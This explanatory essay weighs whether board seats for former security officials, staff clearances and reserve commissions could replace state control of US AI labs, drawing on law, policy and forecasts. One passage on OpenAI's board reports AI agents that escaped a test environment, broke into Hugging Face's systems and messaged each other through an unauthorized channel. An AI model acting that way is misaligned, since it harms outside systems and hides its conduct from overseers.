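# Informal national-security ties to AI labs as a substitute for formal state control

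## Why governments might take over AI labs, and what the informal ties are

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none is state-owned. Politicians, researchers and the labs' own executives now argue over whether that should change. The most drastic alternative is nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its key assets and directs it.

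People from the national-security world have joined AI labs, and people from the labs have joined the military. A former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Some lab employees hold security clearances, and the Army Reserve has made several technology executives officers. These are informal ties, meaning personal or institutional links that carry influence but give the government no right to command the company. The question is whether such ties make it unnecessary for the government to own the labs.

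### Why a state would want control

The most immediate reason for a government to take over an AI lab is military. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) still flies aircraft designed in the 1950s, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as struggling to keep up with AI models whose capabilities multiply within months. It wants the best models inside its own secure systems, with influence over the terms of their use. Once a military depends on a product, a supplier's refusal becomes a security problem, as the Pentagon found in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its model Claude.

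AI's hacking ability is another reason governments might take over labs. Anthropic held its model Mythos back from general release because of its skill at attacking software, and gave it only to selected technology companies and to organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) says that reports in early June 2026 suggested the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The essay concludes that a lab that calls its own model too consequential for an ordinary product launch has already conceded the central premise of state control. That conclusion may be too quick, because Anthropic restricted its own product before anyone ordered it to.

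The risk of theft is another reason a government might take over an AI lab. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and a spy who copies the file has the model. A model that cost billions to make can be stolen in an afternoon, and the thief may be a foreign intelligence service with far more resources than any company's security team.

The last worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. This worry has reached Congress. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a forum in the US Capitol. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that the forum covered loss of control, misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

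Another argument for public ownership is financial. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and put the proceeds into a public wealth fund. Euronews (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Sanders he supported the principle but not the figure. By July Altman was suggesting 5%, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Moon (2026). President Trump has hinted that he likes the general idea, but David Sacks, formerly his chief adviser on AI, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026). Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders go further than Senator Sanders in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), suggesting that AI could run much like a public water or electricity utility.

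Putting a retired general on a company's board does not pay citizens a dividend or turn the company into a utility. If informal ties can replace any kind of government takeover, it is one motivated by security.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

The best-known prediction of such a takeover comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He is also an AI investor (Axios, 2024, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*). He forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner, 2024, *IV. The Project*). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He expects superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than humans, to follow within a few years.

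Aschenbrenner bases his account of how this would happen on two precedents. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid for weeks, and then Congress spent more than a tenth of national income almost at once. The atomic bomb followed a similar course. A few physicists saw the possibility early, the first government committee gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began only in December 1941, after most of the relevant scientists were convinced. For AI, Aschenbrenner expects growing agreement among scientists and executives, then a frightening demonstration (such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself), and then a rush to act. He thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs could well trigger that rush.

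He argues that the labs could not be left to themselves, first because no private company can withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Defending against it would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure government facilities and physical protection of data centres, and he thinks this alone makes a government project necessary. He also wants a chain of command, because a technology that might decide wars should not be controlled by one chief executive or a non-profit board. He trusts courts, Congress and military custom more than any governance structure a lab has invented. He doubts that competing startups would slow down for safety when the warning signs were ambiguous, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which he imagines the situation changing every week.

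He expects a looser arrangement than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. Literal nationalization is possible, he writes, but he expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This might be a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government, with the labs agreeing to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He concedes that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

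Aschenbrenner calls his claim descriptive, a forecast of what will happen whether or not anyone likes it. But much of the chapter argues that a government ought to step in, which supports the forecast only if officials come to see the stakes as he does. He gives no probability. Some of what he predicted has since happened, and Mythos is close to the kind of hacking demonstration he had in mind. The merger has not happened, although the period he gave for it has not ended. He also complained that hardly anyone had worked out how such a project should be run, and a few people have since begun to. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for instance, proposes seven safety features for a project under direct government control, including strict rules on what staff must report upward.

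### The forecast that the labs stay private

The rival view is that companies will go on building the most advanced systems, with the government as customer and regulator. The most careful estimate of the odds comes from a three-hour workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, which they ran with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They asked participants to imagine that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States builds an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, which is close to what Aschenbrenner means by AGI. Participants then estimated how likely it was that a government-led project would build it first. A project counted as government-led if the government both decided when development started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

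On average, the participants put the chance that the government would be in charge at 34%, and they split that figure by type of project.

| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs under government leadership | 14% |
| One private contractor, by voluntary agreement | 9% |
| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization of a company partway through | 4% |
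| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, either because it favors markets on principle or because it lacks the expertise. Four thought the technology might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three expected officials to acquire the technology after a company had built it. But three thought a government project would become more likely if China seemed about to catch up.

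The 4% covers only a government takeover while one particular system is being built. It excludes seizing the company after the model is finished, which two participants thought was more likely. The remaining 66% could include projects under close government oversight. For example, the workshop's definition would still count a project as private if the White House received daily reports on a training run and had the power to halt it, but never used that power and never took the model.

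The estimates are also uncertain, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. A historical comparison gave a higher estimate. Anderson-Samways and Delaney compiled 35 past American innovations in five categories, and weighting the categories equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project. Participants saw this and raised their estimates only slightly. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 13% on a similar question. It would be unwise to rely on any of these figures, but they suggest that professional forecasters find outright nationalization less likely than other kinds of government involvement.

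### Between ownership and independence

Most plausible futures therefore lie between a state-owned lab and a lab the state leaves alone. One possibility is usually called soft nationalization, in which the government increases its control over labs through policy tools short of ownership, such as reporting rules, security requirements or conditions on release. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that this is the more likely course. The Cairo Review's essay argues that it has already begun and predicts that it will proceed in stages. The government would first gain access to information about what the labs are building, then a say over access and release, then a role in their operations through classified work and priority claims on computing power. It would seize labs only if all that failed, or in a crisis.

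Writers define nationalization differently. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" and outright ownership "hard", and opposes both. Under the definitions used here, a 5% stake is not nationalization, because it does not let the government direct the company. Larger stakes are harder to classify. The US government has become the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026), but does not run it as a state firm. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), thinks governments in most democracies are unlikely to seize the labs, and expects nationalization to start with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on public contracts.

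All of this would erode arm's-length independence, in which government and lab decide separately, deal with each other through known rules, and can each refuse the other. A regulator can then block a product it didn't help design, and a company can turn down a contract without fear for the rest of its business. OpenAI, which has an interest in avoiding a government takeover, argues for something similar in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, with elected governments setting the rules and independent bodies overseeing them.

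### The three ties, with dates

Former intelligence and defense officials sit on the labs' boards and advisory councils, as former NSA director Paul Nakasone has at OpenAI. Some lab employees hold security clearances, which make them eligible to receive classified information and which the government can withdraw. Since June 2025, technology executives have also joined a part-time Army Reserve unit, announced in the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They joined by direct commission, which appoints people as military officers without the usual training and promotion.

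A retired general on a company's board brings government experience to the company, while an executive who serves in the military brings the company's experience, and perhaps its interests, to the government. Campaign donations are also part of this relationship, though they are not personal ties. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), nine AI companies with defense business and their employees increased their contributions to members of Congress with power over the Pentagon by about 60% between 2022 and 2024.

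The ties grew up alongside open conflict between the government and one of the labs:

- June 2024: OpenAI appoints Nakasone to its board.
- June 13, 2025: The Army swears in four technology executives as Reserve lieutenant colonels, among them OpenAI's chief product officer.
- August 2025: Anthropic sets up an advisory council on national security that includes former senior officials.
- February and March 2026: Anthropic refuses in public to drop its limits on military use. Trump orders federal agencies to phase out its products, and the Pentagon designates it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from its own systems and from its contractors' work. Anthropic sues on March 9, by the chronology in Small Wars Journal.
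- June 2026: An executive order creates a voluntary channel through which labs can give the government 30 days' access to new models before release.
- June 2026: The government has Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, over a reported way around its safeguards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns developers that their main products "can be suspended with little warning".
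- By mid-August 2026: Military contractors learn that they can, for now, disregard earlier instructions to purge Anthropic's products, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.
- October 30, 2026: The journalist Spencer Ackerman publishes *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

This record raises two questions. The first is whether the ties are enough for a government worried about theft, military access or a dangerous model to get what it needs without taking over the company. The second is how much they reduce the lab's independence from the government and the government's independence from the lab. Answering one does not settle the other, because a tie could be too weak to direct a company and still strong enough to make an official treat it leniently.

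## What state control consists of and when influence can replace it

A government worried about frontier AI may want to know what a lab has built, use it, direct what the lab builds next, stop a release, protect the model from theft, or decide who else gets it. If it owned the lab, it could do all six. Formal powers are authority in law, contract or ownership that a government can enforce against a lab's will. Without ownership, the US government has strong formal powers for some of these functions and almost none for others, so the need for informal ties varies by function.

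| Function | Main formal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what a lab has built | Reporting rules under the Defense Production Act | The order that imposed them on AI labs is no longer in force |
| Using it | Priority orders under the same act; contracts | The lab's own terms of use |
| Directing what it builds next | Compelled contracts; a golden share | Unclear reach over new products; a veto cannot start a project |
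| Stopping a release | Export controls | They cover foreign users only |
| Protecting it from theft | Classification, secrecy orders, contract terms | They mostly miss privately funded work |
| Deciding who else gets it | Export controls; allocation orders | Nobody has tested them on American users of AI |

### Knowing what a lab has built, and using it

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In 2023, President Biden used the information-gathering power in its Title VII to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. His order is no longer in force, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out that the precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all.

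For now, disclosure is voluntary. The June 2026 executive order offers labs classified testing and confidentiality in return for early access, and it rejects any licensing of models. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives nevertheless believe officials now expect early access and consultation before a major launch. Officials can also learn about models from third parties. In the Fable 5 case, the warning about the model's safeguards seems to have come from Amazon's cloud business.

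The government can use Title I of the Defense Production Act to get access to a model. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In practice, officials put a priority rating and a delivery date on a contract, and the company moves it ahead of its other work. For AI, this means the government gets priority access to the same product that other customers buy. Agencies already buy software this way, and nobody seriously disputes their authority to do so.

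The dispute starts when the government wants the product on different terms. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Suppose a lab's terms forbid use in autonomous weapons. Officials could argue that the model is the same product without that clause because its weights are the same. The lab could reply that the restriction is part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording somewhat favors the government, though neither side has an easy case.

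A contract avoids the problem if the lab will sign it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use." This term binds only the companies that agree to it, and others can decline the sale.

### Directing what a lab builds next

Title I also lets the president compel a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein relies on, found that the government has hardly used it since.

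Lawyers disagree about whether these powers can make a company build something it does not already make. Some federal agencies think they can. Baker thinks they cannot, because Congress did not clearly write that power into the law. The hardest case would be an order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain military tasks. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court distrusts claims of vast power based on vague wording, and a lab might argue that training a model is protected speech. Precedent is also discouraging for the government, since a federal magistrate judge in New York rejected one of the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI was relying on a much weaker statute, however, so the government would have a stronger case against a lab.

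Title I also has conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These conditions fit copper better than software, because a lab can serve one more customer without taking the model away from another, although the chips that run the model are scarce.

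The act also needs regular renewal, and was due to lapse on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law on September 2. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal that would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit may restrain a president less than it seems to, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

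None of this lets an official set a lab's research agenda. A golden share comes closer, since it gives a government the right to decide certain matters in a company, however little of the company it owns. The United States obtained its first in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the government may appoint one director and veto plant closures, a move of the headquarters, transfers of jobs abroad and cuts to a promised $11 billion of investment. Three months later, US Steel announced it would close a steelworks with 800 jobs in Granite City, Illinois. The government vetoed the closure, and the company complied.

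The government had a seat on US Steel's board and a veto, and the veto kept the plant open. A public stake in an AI company would give comparable control only if it came with similar rights. Even then, a veto could stop a lab from closing its safety team or moving its data centers, but it could not make the lab start a project. The government got its US Steel share through a review of a foreign takeover, and the companies had to consent to it. It would have no such opening with a lab that has no foreign buyer, though foreign investment in the lab might provide one.

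### Stopping a release and deciding who gets access

No federal agency licenses the release of AI models. Export control is the closest thing the government has to a power to shut off a model. On June 12, 2026, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

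The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security found no precedent for one this broad, covering all foreigners everywhere and a product that previously needed no license.

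Export controls give the government less power than the shutdown suggests. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. A lab that could reliably check its users' citizenship might have kept serving Americans. Export controls therefore let the government decide which foreigners get a model, but they stop a release altogether only while labs cannot make that check. To decide which Americans get it, officials would have to use the allocation power, which they have never tried on AI.

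### Protecting the model from theft

Existing law is weakest at making labs protect their models and methods. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that a lab trains with investors' money normally doesn't qualify. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but the order attaches to a patent application, and a lab that keeps its methods as trade secrets doesn't file one for them. Under export controls, the government can punish a lab for sending model weights abroad, but the controls do little to make the lab guard them well at home.

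Contracts can require better security, usually for the systems that handle government data. If a lab did all its frontier work under government contract, classification could cover all of it, which is roughly the arrangement Aschenbrenner expects.

A lab's interests also come closest to the government's on theft, since no lab wants a foreign service to steal its weights. A private warning from someone the lab trusts could accomplish a lot. The lab's and the government's interests diverge when protection becomes expensive, as it would under the measures Aschenbrenner wants.

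### Influence, control and substitution

The government controls one of these functions if it can use enforceable authority to get the outcome it wants when the lab objects. It has influence if it can make that outcome more likely but the lab can still refuse. Control can be partial. For example, the US Steel share gives the government control over plant closures but not over steel prices.

Substitution needs a more careful definition because a lab that cooperates out of trust looks much like one that cooperates out of fear. Let P(T, F) be the probability that a lab grants a request it would rather refuse, where T is 1 if an informal tie exists and 0 if not, and F is 1 if formal powers exist and 0 if not. A tie substitutes for formal powers if it works about as well alone as they do, meaning that P(1,0) is about as high as P(0,1). It complements them if it adds little by itself but much more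 when the powers also exist.

As an invented example, suppose a lab grants 5% of unwelcome government requests with neither tie nor powers, 10% with the tie alone, 60% with the powers alone and 80% with both. The tie then adds 5 percentage points by itself and 20 when the government can also compel the lab, so it complements the powers rather than replacing them. In the real United States the ties and the powers exist together, so an observer in Washington would see only the 80% and could easily credit all of it to the tie.

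This suggests testing whether a lab yields when the government wants something it does not want to give, and whether it would still yield if the government had no formal powers over it. A lab may also yield because it fears losing a large customer, in which case the result should not be attributed to informal ties such as a retired general on its board.

A state can secure cooperation through powers it never uses. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described negotiation in the "shadow of hierarchy", where the parties bargain freely but know that the state could impose a result. Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl applied the idea to industry in 2008, arguing that the threat of legislation gives companies a reason to regulate themselves. Baker makes much the same point about the Defense Production Act, writing that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage".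 Even a legally doubtful power can have this effect, because a lab facing criminal penalties may prefer to settle rather than test its case in court. This helps explain why the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026.

Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse argued in 2010 that where the state is weak, other pressures can sometimes replace the threat of state intervention, such as companies' own need for order or concern for their reputation. For AI labs, this is most plausible for preventing theft, where the lab already wants much of what the government wants, and much less plausible for a request to delay a profitable product.

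Even a government with all the powers it wanted would have reasons to keep informal ties. Peter Evans gave the classic explanation in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compared how Brazil, India and South Korea built their computer industries. He argued that successful states had both dense connections to business and a professional civil service with its own careers and goals. Officials need the connections to learn enough to make good policy, but unless the civil service is independent, those connections lead to capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with. South Korea came closest to the ideal, but its government also controlled much of the credit its companies needed, so the case does not show what connections can do by themselves.

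Linda Weiss's *America Inc.?* (2014) comes closer to supporting substitution. Weiss traces much of American high technology to the national-security agencies, which worked through organizations that mix public and private features. One is In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA helped create in 1999 to invest in startups with useful technology. In her account, the agencies needed innovative companies that could do without defense business, and public suspicion of big government made direct state ownership unattractive. Neither side simply commands the other. This is good evidence that the United States can get advanced technology without owning the companies that make it. It is weaker evidence that personal ties can replace state control, since the organizations Weiss describes rely on budgets, contracts and investments.

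### Three imaginary labs

Officials might ask a lab to let government scientists test a new model before release to see whether it can help someone make biological weapons. The lab wants to know too, and a former intelligence official on its board knows whom to call, so testing starts within days instead of months. The government needs no formal power to get what it wants. But the lab would have agreed anyway, so the tie saved time without changing the decision. If labs would willingly agree to most of what a government wants, it has little reason to nationalize them.

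Now suppose officials want the lab to hold back a model for three months while they repair weaknesses in government networks. A competitor is about to launch something similar, and the lab refuses. The former official can argue for the delay, but as a director he owes his duty to the company and has one vote. He might persuade the other directors, especially if they respect his judgment about the danger. If he fails and the government has no formal power to require the delay, the lab will release the model. If the government does have that power, he can tell the board that a letter from the Commerce Department may arrive that evening. His colleagues are then likely to listen more closely, so the formal power complements his informal influence.

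The third lab has hired well-connected people, but they served the previous president. They know how the agencies operate, and career staff may still return their calls. However, the new president's appointees may regard them as opponents, which could make the lab's best channel a liability even if the lab would gladly cooperate. Formal rights survive an election more easily. The Spokesman-Review reports that Nippon wanted the US Steel golden share to expire after three or four years, and that Trump's officials insisted it last forever. According to company filings that PublicSource described, Trump or someone he names controls the share while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments control it under his successors.

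### China's special management shares

Some arrangements that look like informal ties give the state formal rights. Since 2013 the Chinese authorities have promoted "special management shares", small stakes that carry unusual rights, first for state media companies and later for private internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Weibo, a social media company, told investors that the buyer of a similar 1% stake in one of its subsidiaries could appoint one of three directors and veto certain content decisions.

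The Weibo stake comes with a veto, which gives the Chinese government formal control over the matters it covers, even though its one director in three can be outvoted. The stake is small, but the veto makes it a stronger tie than a retired general on an American lab's board. Beijing can also use licenses, cybersecurity reviews, model registration and the allocation of computing power against a company that ignores the government's director. The Cairo Review calls this system "state steering" and suggests that it leaves the government little need to seize Chinese labs.

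Three things distinguish such an arrangement from an informal tie: who chose the director, who can remove him, and what the company needs his consent to do. The Chinese state chose the ByteDance director, while OpenAI chose Nakasone itself.

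## Former intelligence and defense officials on boards and advisory councils

Paul Nakasone ran the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, until early 2024. He is the best-known former security official at an AI lab. As a director, he votes on what the company does, which gives him more formal power than most of the others, who can only advise.

### Nakasone at OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as a security measure, writing that it needed to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data, and that Nakasone would also help it understand how AI can detect cyberattacks. The company expected him to help defend it against "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", the Associated Press (2024) reported. He immediately joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had created the committee only weeks earlier, in late May 2024, after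 the two leaders of its long-term safety team resigned and one of them publicly complained that products had taken priority over safety.

At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. The board gave it more authority that September, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware later made this authority a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. Since October 2025 OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business it controls, OpenAI Group. The business is a public benefit corporation, which must by law pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) it can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. No federal agency has comparable power over releases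 to American users.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. But it doubts that the committee can watch the company closely, because no public evidence shows that the members have their own staff, and because they are part-time. Nakasone, for instance, was also the founding director of a national-security institute at Vanderbilt University when he joined.

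A government that hoped to learn about dangerous models through a friendly director would learn only what reached that director. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel since May. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

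Nakasone remained in both posts well into 2026. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed him as an independent director in June, and Inside Philanthropy listed him on both the board and the committee in August.

### Advisers, a trustee and a serving official

Anthropic created its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on August 27, 2025. The council's job is to help the company find uses for AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, and to deepen its partnerships with government, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. It started with 11 members. They included a former deputy director of the CIA; Patrick Shanahan, acting defense secretary in Trump's first term; and the former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat, as CDO Magazine (2025) reported. Others came from the Energy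 and Justice departments.

Members of Anthropic's advisory council may know more about the government than anyone on its board, but they have no vote. A director of a Delaware company has a legal right to inspect its records for purposes related to the role, while an adviser sees only what the company chooses to show. Anthropic can also ignore the council's advice or dissolve it. The company was in open conflict with the Pentagon six months after setting up the council.

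Richard Fontaine, a former National Security Council and State Department official, has a more powerful position at Anthropic. He sits on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the board, though trustees cannot tell directors how to vote. When Anthropic appointed him, it cited the growing overlap between AI and national security.

OpenAI has kept recruiting too. On November 2, 2026, it named Dan Driscoll its senior counselor for national security modernization, two months after he resigned as secretary of the Army. OpenAI says he will advise its leadership and outside partners, with a focus on US allies. Driscoll left the Army post on bad terms, having reportedly clashed with Defense Secretary Hegseth over promotions and the scale of military modernization. He presumably still has many friends in the Army, but that may not help OpenAI with Hegseth's office.

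The most unusual appointment is Paul Christiano's. An AI safety researcher, he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. Unlike Nakasone or Driscoll, he still works for the government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation states that he will recuse himself in that job, and the recusal covers everything to do with OpenAI and all model evaluations. This protects OpenAI's competitors from having their models tested by a member of a rival's board. It also means that the government loses his help with evaluations, the work he was best known for there, and cannot properly use him as its channel to OpenAI.

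### What a director owes the company

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe the company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves or another organization. In an ordinary company, this usually means serving the long-term interests of shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

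OpenAI Group's directors work under a stricter rule on safety and security issues. They may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is supposed to benefit.

A retired general on such a board has no authority to pass on orders from the state. He would breach his duty of loyalty if he voted for something only because the Pentagon wanted it, or if he secretly reported the company's plans to his old agency. He may still repeat the government's arguments, and vote for what it wants if he honestly believes it is right for the company and its mission. The company must obey a valid legal order whether or not a general sits on its board.

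The law can much more easily stop directors from taking government orders than from sympathizing with the government. A director who spent 37 years in the military may sincerely see the mission much as the Pentagon does. Courts rarely second-guess directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith, so a vote based on that view would be almost impossible to challenge.

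California and Delaware negotiated enforceable rights over OpenAI's governance without placing anyone on its board. California's agreement entitles its attorney general to regular meetings with the company's leaders and to 21 days' notice before the Foundation approves a change of control or of mission. A San Francisco court settles disputes. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. The two states had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general, unlike the Pentagon, supervise charities.

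### What former officials still owe the government

Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific contract or case that they personally worked on. A 2017 law also bars retired three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Pentagon, or helping others prepare to lobby it, for two years. Nakasone retired with four stars, so the ban covered roughly his first year and a half at OpenAI. For at least a year after leaving, an official of Driscoll's rank may not contact his former department to influence it on a company's behalf. That restriction interferes little with a job focused on allied governments.

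These rules restrict what a former official may say to the government on a company's behalf. Congress wrote them to prevent companies from buying influence, and they do little to limit the government's influence over companies. For example, they do not stop a serving official from asking a former one to raise something with his board.

Secrecy obligations limit what former officials can tell a board. People who receive classified information promise never to disclose it without permission, and intelligence officers generally must submit what they write for review even after they leave. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced this review requirement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it. He lost his earnings from the book, although the government did not claim in court that it contained classified information. Disclosing classified information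 can also be a crime. A former NSA director may therefore know how foreign spies break into companies like OpenAI but be unable to tell most of his fellow directors, though he can say that he takes a threat seriously and ask them to trust him.

Career officers who retire from the regular forces with a pension also keep a legal tie to the military. They remain subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, and the Pentagon can recall them to active duty. This applies to Nakasone but not to former civilian officials such as Shanahan or former senators such as Blunt and Tester.

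In theory, then, the Pentagon could recall Nakasone and give him orders, but it would gain little at OpenAI. A military order must have a lawful military purpose, and an order about how to vote on a private company's board would be hard to defend. His orders would also clearly conflict with his duty to the company, so he would have to step aside or resign. The Foundation can also replace any director of OpenAI Group at any time, so recall might well remove him from the board without giving the government control of his vote.

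The Pentagon could also punish a retired officer for opposing it, as the case of Mark Kelly shows. In November 2025 Kelly, a retired Navy captain and Democratic senator from Arizona, appeared with five other members of Congress in a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. Hegseth censured him in January 2026 and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank and pension. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported Kelly in court, he could also have been recalled to active duty, and Hegseth talked of criminal prosecution.

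Kelly sued, and on February 12, 2026, Judge Richard Leon of the federal district court in Washington blocked the punishment while the case continued. The government argued that the limits on active-duty officers' speech, which are stricter than those on civilians, should also apply to retired officers. Leon found that no court had ever extended them that far and wrote, "This Court will not be the first to do so!" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*). A former top Air Force lawyer told the magazine that the Pentagon's case was novel.

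The government appealed. At a hearing on May 7, the three appeals judges disagreed over whether Kelly had told anyone to disobey lawful orders, and Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* described a split decision as likely. Law360 listed no ruling by mid-June. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that the panel leaned towards Kelly, but that Judge Florence Pan thought the court could rule for him without deciding what standard applies to retired officers in general.

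Such a narrow ruling would leave a retired general at an AI lab unsure of his own legal position. Leon protected Kelly's public statements but didn't free retired officers from military law. In 2022 the same appeals court upheld the court-martial of a Marine for a sexual assault committed after he left active service, while he was in a reserve status much like retirement. If someone in Nakasone's position criticized the Pentagon's treatment of AI companies and Hegseth tried to punish him, he would have a good case, but winning it might take a year in court, so he might prefer to keep quiet. Many of his peers have spoken up, however. According to States United Democracy Center's *Kelly v. Hegseth*, 41 former military leaders, including former secretaries of the Army and Navy, joined a brief supporting Kelly.

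### Outside directors at foreign-owned contractors

The United States also has a formal version of putting retired officials on boards, which it uses when a foreign company owns an American defense contractor. The contractor cannot do classified work until the Pentagon is satisfied that the owner can't access the secrets. One common solution is a special security agreement between the Pentagon, the contractor and its foreign owner. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, operates under one.

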